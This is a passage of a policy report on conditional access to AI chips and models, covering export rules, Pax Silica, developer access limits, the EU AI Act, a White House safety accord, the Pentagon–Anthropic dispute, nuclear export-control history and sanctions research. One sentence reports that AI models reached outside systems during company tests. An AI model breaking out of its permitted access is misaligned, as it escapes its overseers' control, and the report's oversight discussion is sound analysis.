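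Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States can qualify for an exemption in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, even if the Malaysian company has better security. Nationality is an attractive test because it is quick to check and hard to fake for long, but it means a local company can't qualify by improving its security.

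Johnson connects the rule to growing concern about AI's use in hacking and in designing biological weapons. If that was part of the motive, nationality is a poor criterion, because an American developer could cause the same harm with the same chips. The rule makes more sense as a way to slow Chinese developers, but even then it is hard to reconcile with the licences for China. If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, they would total about 1,160 times the new threshold. The bureau could answer that offshore data centres may hold Blackwell chips, which the January policy does not allow into China. It could also answer that it can examine each licence but could not previously see who was renting.

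The cost of the new rule falls mostly on cloud companies and their suppliers. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also expects that Chinese developers may train more of their models at home and run them abroad. Some of the lost business was probably with customers who posed no particular danger, as usually happens when a rule sorts buyers by nationality. Older contracts are also in legal doubt, because the bureau made claims about past offshore deals that Morrison Foerster call "contestable".

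### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries, in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. At first sight, the group looks like the beginnings of a club. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China. By the summer of 2026 the group had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

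Ten of the members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, in which they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure behind them. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*.

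The signatories' duties are light. They will draw up a joint list of critical technologies and join five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration does not itself create tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. The members share a concern about security and the unauthorised transfer of technology. The requirement for joining is mostly political, since a government has to be willing to side with Washington in a contest with Beijing.

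The benefits are also modest so far:

- Pax Pass, which will start in Panama, is meant to speed approved shipments of AI equipment through customs. The United States committed $50 million to it.
- Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University, will teach advanced manufacturing.
- The State Department intends to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had actually provided.

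The list does not include access to chips. On the day that Singapore signed the declaration, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule that made Singapore one of the five countries needing a licence. Canada needs no licence, though Bean notes that it is not a member. In Buchanan's terms, Pax Silica has members but does not exclude non-members from chips, the good that its members are most likely to want.

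The group, however, leans against strict safety regulation. At the group's June 2026 summit, the State Department presented a declaration on "AI opportunity". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed it, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). A member that required dangerous-capability tests as a condition of access would be going against a declaration that many of its partners had signed.

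China's official press has attacked Pax Silica anyway. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain. That is polemical, but an outsider that sees the group this way is unlikely to believe a later promise of admission for good safety practice. Pax Silica could still be useful to a safety scheme, since its members include most of the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. They already meet and will soon share a list of technologies. They would need to agree on a safety standard and on what to withhold from those who fail it, and the San Francisco Declaration requires neither.

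### Who may use the strongest models

Now that the control on weights is gone, developers make most of the decisions about who may use a closed American model. Their stricter limits mainly concern hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic instead gave access to large technology companies, such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before others had similar tools.

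OpenAI chose to offer access more widely. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, security workers who prove their identity can use models that refuse fewer of their requests. A company can apply for its whole team.

These arrangements come closer to a safety condition than any other American arrangement that withholds something. The developer is trying to prevent serious harm, and it relaxes its limits for customers who give evidence that they will not cause it. But the evidence concerns who the customers are and what work they do, so a bank can pass without showing that it builds its own AI carefully. The developer sets the test, judges the results and closes the account of anyone who breaks the terms. Rejected applicants cannot appeal to an independent body. This process is quick, which matters when a new model can find thousands of software flaws, but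 it also leaves a company to decide which countries' hospitals and power grids get the first chance to repair their software. Arvenia's cyber-defence agency might have a very good claim to access but not know whom to persuade.

Other limits depend on nationality. American developers do not offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its refusal to any company more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported region, wherever the company operates. Anthropic argued that such firms could face legal pressure to share data or help their intelligence services, and could distill its models to advance their own. The limit concerns security and political alignment. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is refused because of its owners, even if its own record is clean, much as it would be under the chip rules.

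Friendly countries have noticed how easily such access can end. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* reports that in the week of Pax Silica's June summit, S. Krishnan, a senior official in India's technology ministry, sought American assurances against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs". India had joined the group and later signed the San Francisco Declaration.

### Selling in Europe

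The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that want access to the EU market of about 450 million people. Any company that offers a general-purpose model there must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. A company from outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it.

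Heavier duties apply to a model with "systemic risk", meaning one capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though a company can argue otherwise and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Article 55 requires the company to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft. These duties apply equally to developers from California, Hangzhou or Arvenia.

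A developer in Europe does most of the testing itself and may start selling without a certificate, whereas an American chip exporter that needs a licence must wait for permission. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with outside experts if necessary. If it has serious concerns, the Commission can request under Article 93 that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that ignores such a request, or breaches its other duties, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties.

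A company with $100 billion in turnover could be fined at most $3 billion. That might be less than the profit from releasing a model a few months earlier, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the more serious threat for the richest developers. Regulators who used that power would face complaints from the US government and from European businesses that rely on the model, and recalling an open-weight model would be even harder.

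In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they meet their duties. Most large Western developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Companies may lawfully refuse because they can prove compliance in other ways, but those that do can expect more questions from the AI Office.

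A developer can also withhold a product from Europe instead of complying with its rules. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denied companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision, and that argument was largely about privacy law. When this happens, Europeans lose a product, and the developer doesn't have to change how it builds its models.

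### Audits without a penalty

In the United States the nearest counterpart to Europe's duties is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company training or deploying frontier models should set up:

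1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and that keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. A committee of the board of directors that hears from all of them and makes sure that managers fix what they find.

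The concern about hacking was not hypothetical, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests.

Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies must have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they know the minimum they are auditing against. This will make the early reports hard to compare, but the delay may otherwise not matter much, since a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works.

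Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. A company that missed the deadline might embarrass itself and the White House, but it would not lose chips, customers or the right to release a model. The accord covers safety directly and includes an outside checker, whereas the chip rules leave safety out but carry a penalty that companies fear. Nvidia signed the accord and sells most of the chips, so the government could fairly easily link the accord to the chip rules by asking Nvidia's largest customers for a clean audit, but the accord doesn't commit anyone to do so.

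### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A buyer can also use access to its business to press a developer to loosen its limits. The US Department of Defense did this in early 2026. It had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its staff used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow the model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

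Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could assemble scattered public data into a picture of anyone's life, a capability the law had not yet adapted to. The department replied that it did not intend to do anything illegal, and that a private company should not be able to veto military decisions that belong to elected officials and those who answer to them. Both sides had a point. A supplier that can switch off a weapon system in a crisis is a danger to any army. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can usually buy elsewhere.

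On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said the department would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. He formally confirmed the label in early March. It threatened Anthropic's sales to other defence contractors as well as its own contract. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work and said the terms protected similar limits.

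Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

The dispute matters for conditional access because the Pentagon is part of the same government that issues chip licences. Officials who enforce a safety standard abroad may serve a president who regards a similar standard at home as an obstacle. The dispute also shows how much the limits a developer sets depend on its rivals. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for a particular use, but the Pentagon had other suppliers within hours, so the refusal hurt Anthropic more than it hurt the Pentagon.

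### The rules compared

The table covers the arrangements above that remain relevant after the repeal of the Diffusion Rule.

| Good | Condition | Kind of condition | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for G42 and Humain | Security, reporting, protection against diversion | Security, non-diversion, political alignment | US Commerce Department | Loss of licence |
| H200-class chips for China | American buyers first, screened users, no military use | Non-diversion, security, commercial protection | Exporter, US test laboratory, Commerce Department | Refusal of licence |
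| Chips for the five added countries | A licence, unless the buyer qualifies as American | Non-diversion | Commerce Department | Refusal of licence |
| Chips for data centres abroad | A licence if Chinese or other embargoed customers use more than 12,000,000 TPP | Non-diversion, political alignment | Exporters and data centres, then Commerce Department | Refusal of licence, future export restrictions |
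| Pax Silica's shipping and training programmes | Political cooperation on supply chains | Political alignment, security | Member governments | None specified |
| Strongest cyber-capable models | Proven identity and defensive work | Safety | The developer | Loss of access |
| Anthropic's services generally | No majority ownership from China or other unsupported regions | Security, political alignment | Anthropic | Refusal of service |
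| The EU market for general-purpose models | Documentation; testing and risk reduction for the most powerful models | Safety, security | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| None (White House Accord) | Internal controls and outside audits | Safety | Internal teams, auditors, company boards | None in law |
| Pentagon contracts | Permission for any lawful use | Political alignment | Department of Defense | Loss of contracts, "supply chain risk" label |

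## How well have export control groups kept technology from outsiders?

Since 1949, governments have formed export control groups to stop one supplier from taking orders that another refuses. Members agree on which sensitive goods to control and which buyers to refuse. The groups have made nuclear weapons and missiles slower and more expensive to build, but they have seldom stopped a country that was both determined and technically able. It is harder to judge how much they contributed to the world's restraint, because most countries never tried to get the technology they withheld.

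### The promise not to undercut

Each group starts from a list of goods, described closely enough for a customs officer to recognise them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 members and keeps two lists, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. One covers things made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and their fuel, and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Each member government writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members change the lists and admit newcomers by consensus, so a single member can block either.

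Suppose an Arvenian company asks a German firm for machine tools that could also shape parts for a bomb programme. Germany blocks the sale and notifies the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). If the company then tries Japan, the Japanese government is not supposed to approve the sale without first consulting Germany. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, calls this the "no undercut" policy. Japan could consult Germany and still approve the sale, and the NSG could not punish it, because the NSG is a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcement. But Japan would know that Germany had seen a reason to worry, and Germany would hear about the sale in time to object.

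The five main groups differ in how firmly a refusal by one member binds the rest.

| Group | Started | Goods | When one member has refused a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949 | Arms and advanced technology for the Soviet bloc | Any member could veto sales of the most sensitive goods |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear and related dual-use goods | Others consult before selling |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Others consult before selling |
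| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Others consult before selling |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use technology, including chips | Others may sell, and report some of these sales afterwards |

### From India's test to inspecting everything

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. A reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

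The NPT already required suppliers to insist on inspections of what they sold, but it did little to discourage them from selling the plants that make bomb material. France, a major exporter, had not signed it. Kissinger therefore began secret talks with six other suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union. The French feared being seen as part of a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without them. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus.

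That promise got the group started but later held it back. The first guidelines called for restraint in selling the most sensitive plants and for inspection of listed exports. They did not require a buyer to open its other nuclear sites to inspection, so a country could run an inspected foreign reactor next to an uninspected plant of its own. France opposed asking buyers for more. The members stopped meeting in 1978 because they disagreed about this and other next steps.

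The NSG's meetings resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had got. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and much of its effort had gone into buying dual-use goods that the guidelines didn't cover. In 1992 the NSG adopted a dual-use list with 67 categories of goods. It also agreed that a country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities, present and future, before buying anything on the NSG's list of specifically nuclear goods. The United States had put that condition on its own exports in 1978, so for fourteen years its companies could lose orders to foreign competitors that asked for less.

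Of the five groups' rules, the 1992 rule comes closest to conditional access. A buyer can choose to meet the condition, and an outside agency checks whether it has. NTI reports that the members have refused few parties to the NPT, and that nearly all their refusals concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. Arvenia would understand how to buy a reactor under this rule far better than how to buy chips under the American rules.

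Powerful members have nevertheless bent the rule for friendly countries. After the Cold War, first Russia and then China exported nuclear equipment to India and Pakistan, although neither buyer had opened all its facilities to inspection (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Some of these sales fell under older contracts, which the rule exempted, and Russia justified one fuel delivery on safety grounds. In 2008 the whole group exempted India from the rule.

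### The Khan network

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed to separate the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had an understanding from 1960 to keep the technology secret, but the National Security Archive notes that it could not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took home centrifuge designs and knowledge of which European firms made the parts, and Pakistan then set about buying them.

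The Chinese government also helped Pakistan, giving it enrichment technology, highly enriched uranium and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, according to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009). China was not yet a member of the NSG. From 1987 to 2002 Pakistan, through Khan, passed nuclear technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan's network shipped goods through Dubai and had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, both outside the NSG. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying such parts to Libya diverted to Italy, and Libya gave up its programme two months later.

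Khan's network got around the group by building a supply chain that did not depend on its members. Once Khan had the designs, the network could respond to a refusal in Germany by finding a workshop elsewhere. A country that the members had tried to keep out became a supplier that had not agreed to the group's export rules. Any scheme that leaves a capable country outside for long runs this risk.

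Libya also shows that obtaining technology is not always enough. It had money, designs and a willing supplier, but could not make the machines work.

### Missiles, chemicals and Soviet submarines

CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) was the strictest of the groups. The United States and its allies used it to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. The members shared an obvious enemy and most relied on the United States for their defence, but companies still cheated. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers, after falsely describing it to officials. The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing, but central planning would have held it back in any case, so nobody can say how much of the gap CoCom caused. The members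 closed CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The Australia Group formed after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, made partly with ingredients bought from Western companies. Many of these chemicals are hard to control because they are also used to make pesticides, plastics and medicines. The group also controls only exports, so its rules did not cover the chemicals that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought inside Japan, a founding member. A chip agreement that covered only exports would likewise miss a dangerous developer based in a supplier country.

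The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) grew from seven members in 1987 to 34 in 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*. Members accept a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of the most sensitive goods, chiefly complete rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Experts disagree sharply about how well the regime has worked. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, argued that the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction had been "suppressed to a remarkable degree". An article from the Arms Control Association called the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

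Much of the dispute concerns the same few cases. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint missile called Condor II, and Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan gave up missile or space rocket programmes. The sceptical article accepts that the embargo contributed in the strongest of these cases, but only alongside other causes. Argentina, for example, was also short of money, under direct American pressure and newly eager for good relations with the West. More encouragingly for anyone designing a club, the article reports that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic decided to destroy old ballistic missiles partly in order to join. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to several of the countries that members had refused to supply.

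### Wassenaar without Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, and its founders invited Russia to join. It is the export control group whose list covers chips and chipmaking machines, and also the weakest group. When members sell something that another member has refused to sell, they have to report only some of these sales, and they have up to two months to do so.

The consensus rule became a serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Western members were unlikely to get Russia to agree to new controls aimed largely at Russia and China. Several of them, including Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Japan, instead put similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology into their national laws. In September 2024 the United States added similar controls and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent rules. This in effect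 created a small club whose members got easier trade in return for matching export controls, though membership did not depend on AI safety.

The most important controls on chipmaking also came from outside the group. When the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, it could not by itself stop every sale by the Dutch company ASML or by Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron. The Netherlands had withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019. After months of talks, the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for some of ASML's second-best machines in September, though neither rule named China.

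Chinese chipmakers took advantage of the interval. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders, which is plausible, but the machines still reached China. Because a lithography machine lasts for decades, a gap of nearly a year between the first supplier's refusal and the last one's weakens controls far more than it would with chips. In the summer of 2023 China also began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips.

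These three countries moved much faster than the NSG, which took eighteen years to require full inspection. Their group was small and did not need Russia's agreement. Belfield attributes the allied chip producers' cooperation to shared concern about China's capabilities and to the politics of their alliance with the United States.

### What the statistics can tell

Researchers have tried to measure whether nuclear help leads to nuclear weapons. If it does, withholding it should prevent some.

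Kroenig studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Twelve had received "sensitive" nuclear help, meaning bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or help building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. In a simple comparison, his estimates imply that these countries acquired the bomb at about 28 times the rate of the others. The ratio fell to eight after he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other differences, and to about four when he compared only countries that already had weapons programmes. It was above 13 when he paired recipients with similar countries that got no help.

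The estimates all agree in direction, but they rest on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and only three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received sensitive nuclear help. The other nine of the twelve countries that received such help, including Japan and Egypt, had not built a weapon by 2000.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. If Fuhrmann is right, a supplier that sells only to countries that follow the rules may still help some of them pursue weapons later. India's test fits his account better than Kroenig's, since Kroenig does not count a reactor as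 sensitive help.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disagreed, at least about power stations. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor began nuclear weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17 per cent a year, compared with 0.25 per cent for countries without one. Counting reactors under construction as well reverses the result, to 0.51 per cent with and 0.20 per cent without. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual level, and both rest on few cases. Only about fifteen programmes began, one of them in a country with a working reactor and four in countries with a reactor working or under construction. Miller also found no significant link between power reactors and starting a weapons programme in models that allowed for industry, income and security.

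Miller objects to Fuhrmann's data because more than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. He explains his own result by arguing that a country with nuclear power stations attracts inspectors and spies, and that a bomb programme would put its electricity supply at risk. When he wrote, thirty-one countries were running nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the NSG. His explanation bears directly on conditional access because it implies that suppliers have more influence over a customer than over a country they have never sold anything to.

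### The countries that were never refused

All these studies face a selection problem because suppliers do not choose their customers at random. Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that governments give sensitive nuclear help when it would constrain an enemy and withhold it when it would threaten them. China helped Pakistan because both feared India, but that fear was also why Pakistan wanted the bomb. Since the help and the bomb partly share a cause, a simple comparison of countries with and without help overstates the effect of the help.

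Refusals can also look useless when suppliers refuse the countries that most want a bomb. In a hypothetical example, ten of 100 countries badly want one, and suppliers refuse those ten and serve the other 90. Eight of the ten would have succeeded with foreign supplies, but only five succeed without them, so refusal prevents three bombs. Yet a researcher who compared the two groups would find that half the refused countries built a bomb and none of the supplied ones did, so refusal would appear to cause proliferation.

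Statistical adjustments help only with differences that researchers can measure. Kroenig could match countries by income and rivalry but not by how much their leaders wanted a bomb. Comparing only countries with weapons programmes partly accounts for that desire, and his estimate from that comparison was much smaller. There is also no database of governments that considered a programme, saw how hard it would be to buy the parts and quietly dropped the idea.

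### The sceptical case

R. Scott Kemp, a former State Department adviser, thinks controls on technology have mattered little for decades. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him as saying that fourteen countries had done so with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The technical barrier was real in the 1950s but disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary manufacturing improved while the machines stayed the same.

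Yet most of the countries that developed centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build weapons. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the difficulty today is running a research programme well, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do, and that other countries hold back mainly because they lack the will. Countries that face no serious threat prefer good relations with the United States and others to having a bomb.

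By contrast, David Albright, who has long studied illicit nuclear trade, found in *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2001) that few countries seeking the bomb had been able to manage without outside help. Both can be right, since Kemp mostly describes what countries could do and Albright describes what they did. An American study from the early years of the centrifuge, which the National Security Archive published in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, had already found that even a fairly undeveloped country could build a secret plant, but would need help to do it quickly. Controls that only cause delay still have some value, because a country's government or its enemies may change in the meantime.

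Kemp's explanation is also more compatible with conditional access than his title suggests. If countries hold back because they value trade and security ties, then those ties provide the incentive that Nordhaus wanted a tariff to provide. Kemp's evidence does undermine the hope of keeping a country incapable when it is unwilling to hold back.

### How AI chips compare

Across the five groups, controls seem to have worked best where there were few suppliers, the suppliers feared the same thing, substitutes were slow to appear and everyone knew exactly which items were controlled. Five groups are too few to prove this, and people picked out the pattern in hindsight.

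Having few suppliers makes a technology easier to control, and the most advanced AI chips all depend on ASML's machines, whereas reactor fuel comes from a dozen countries. Less advanced chips don't have this advantage to the same degree, because the Netherlands and Japan both make older types of lithography machine and China is trying to make them too.

The weakest point for a safety scheme is the need for a shared threat. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because new nuclear powers worried it as well as the United States. The threat today's chip suppliers agree on is mostly the Chinese military. A safety scheme would need the Dutch and the Japanese to refuse to sell to a friendly, profitable customer like Arvenia because its developers skipped their tests, and an alliance against China gives them no reason to do that.

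Outsiders have a harder time developing substitutes for chips than they did for centrifuges. A basic centrifuge from the 1960s is still good enough for making a bomb, so outsiders only had to reach a fixed level of technology, while Huawei has to catch up with a competitor that keeps improving. But if a scheme is meant to prevent a particular danger, the capability needed to cause it doesn't change, and outsiders will reach it as they did with the centrifuge.

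A list of controlled chips can be very clear, because anyone can calculate a chip's total processing performance. But keeping a list clear takes a lot of work. The missile regime's experts continually update a highly technical annex, according to the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*. Clear limits also make it easier for companies to design around them, as Nvidia did with the H800, so a chip list needs frequent revision by a body that one unfriendly member cannot block.

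The condition on the buyer would be much less clear than the list of controlled items. An NSG member deciding whether to sell a reactor checks whether the IAEA has agreed to inspect all the buyer's nuclear activities, which is a yes-or-no question. Chip suppliers would have to agree on which safety tests Arvenia's developers must pass and whom to trust to confirm that they had passed.

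## How often do economic sanctions change a government's conduct?

By the usual counts, about a third of sanctions at least partly succeed, but published rates range from 4 to 56 per cent because researchers disagree about what counts as a sanction or a success. Friendly governments facing small demands give in far more often than hostile ones facing large demands, and some governments give in before any sanction starts.

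### Forty successes or five

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases from the First World War to 2000 and judged about a third of them successful. In their 1990 edition, they counted 40 of 115 cases as successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender (the country imposing the sanctions) got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a case needed at least 3 on both.

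Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes and accepted only five, or 4 per cent of all 115 cases. He attributed 18 of the outcomes to military force, assassinations or coups. He found no meaningful concession in eight cases, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and considered three too unclear to classify.

Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. Indian troops conquered Hyderabad in four days in 1948, so the economic blockade can hardly have caused its defeat. The League of Nations rejected sanctions against Greece in 1925 and threatened it with warships instead. Other cases depend on the researcher's judgement. Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956 under both American financial pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat. Pape credits the Soviet threat, but many historians think the run on the pound mattered more.

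The two counts also measure different things. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions contributed to a good outcome, while Pape asked whether they could produce one without force. Pape's question is closer to the one facing a chip supplier that doesn't plan to back its refusal with military force.

### Threats, settlements and unfinished cases

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, assembled a much larger collection of 1,412 cases. Nearly half are purely about trade, and in 567 the sender made a threat but never carried it out. The target gave in, at least partly, in 384 of the 1,024 cases where they could establish the outcome.

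Sanctions succeeded in 27 per cent of all the cases, or 38 per cent of those with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises these figures to 41 and 56 per cent. The same data can therefore give success rates that differ by a factor of two, depending on which cases and outcomes are counted.

The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger still, with 1,794 cases from 1950 to the end of 2025 in its fifth release, which leaves out threats. The New York Times (2022) reported an earlier estimate by the database's researchers that sanctions completely achieved about 35 per cent of their goals. The researchers judge success largely from official announcements, which calls for some caution because a government that wants to end an unpopular sanction has a reason to say it worked.

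The success rate also depends on whether it includes unfinished cases. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, used the fourth release to study 455 sanctions meant to defend human rights. About 40 per cent had ended in total or partial success, 5 per cent in a settlement and 15 per cent in failure, while the other 40 per cent were still in place. The success rate is therefore 40 per cent of all cases, or two-thirds of the finished ones. If the unfinished cases have continued because the target will not yield, the lower figure is fairer.

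| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition | 115 | A good outcome to which sanctions contributed | About a third |
| Pape | The same 115 | A significant concession with no more credible explanation | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 | The target gives in, at least partly | 27%, or 38% of known outcomes |
| Morgan and colleagues, loose | 1,412 | The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41%, or 56% of known outcomes |
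| Felbermayr and colleagues, human rights only | 455 | Total or partial success, mostly by official account | 40%, or two-thirds of finished cases |

### Governments that give in early

A government that expects to give in once sanctions begin to hurt would do better to give in when they are threatened and avoid the damage. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argued in 2003 that this makes sanctions look weaker than they are, because the governments that end up under sanctions are the stubborn ones.

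Suppose a country threatens 100 governments with sanctions, and 40 give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those give in later. Someone who studied only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25 per cent, although threats and sanctions together worked on 55 per cent of the governments.

The real data lean the same way, but less dramatically. On the looser definition, 262 of Morgan and colleagues' 576 successes came at the threat stage. That works out at 46 per cent of the cases that never went beyond a threat, compared with 37 per cent of those in which the sender imposed sanctions. (Both figures treat unknown outcomes as failures.)

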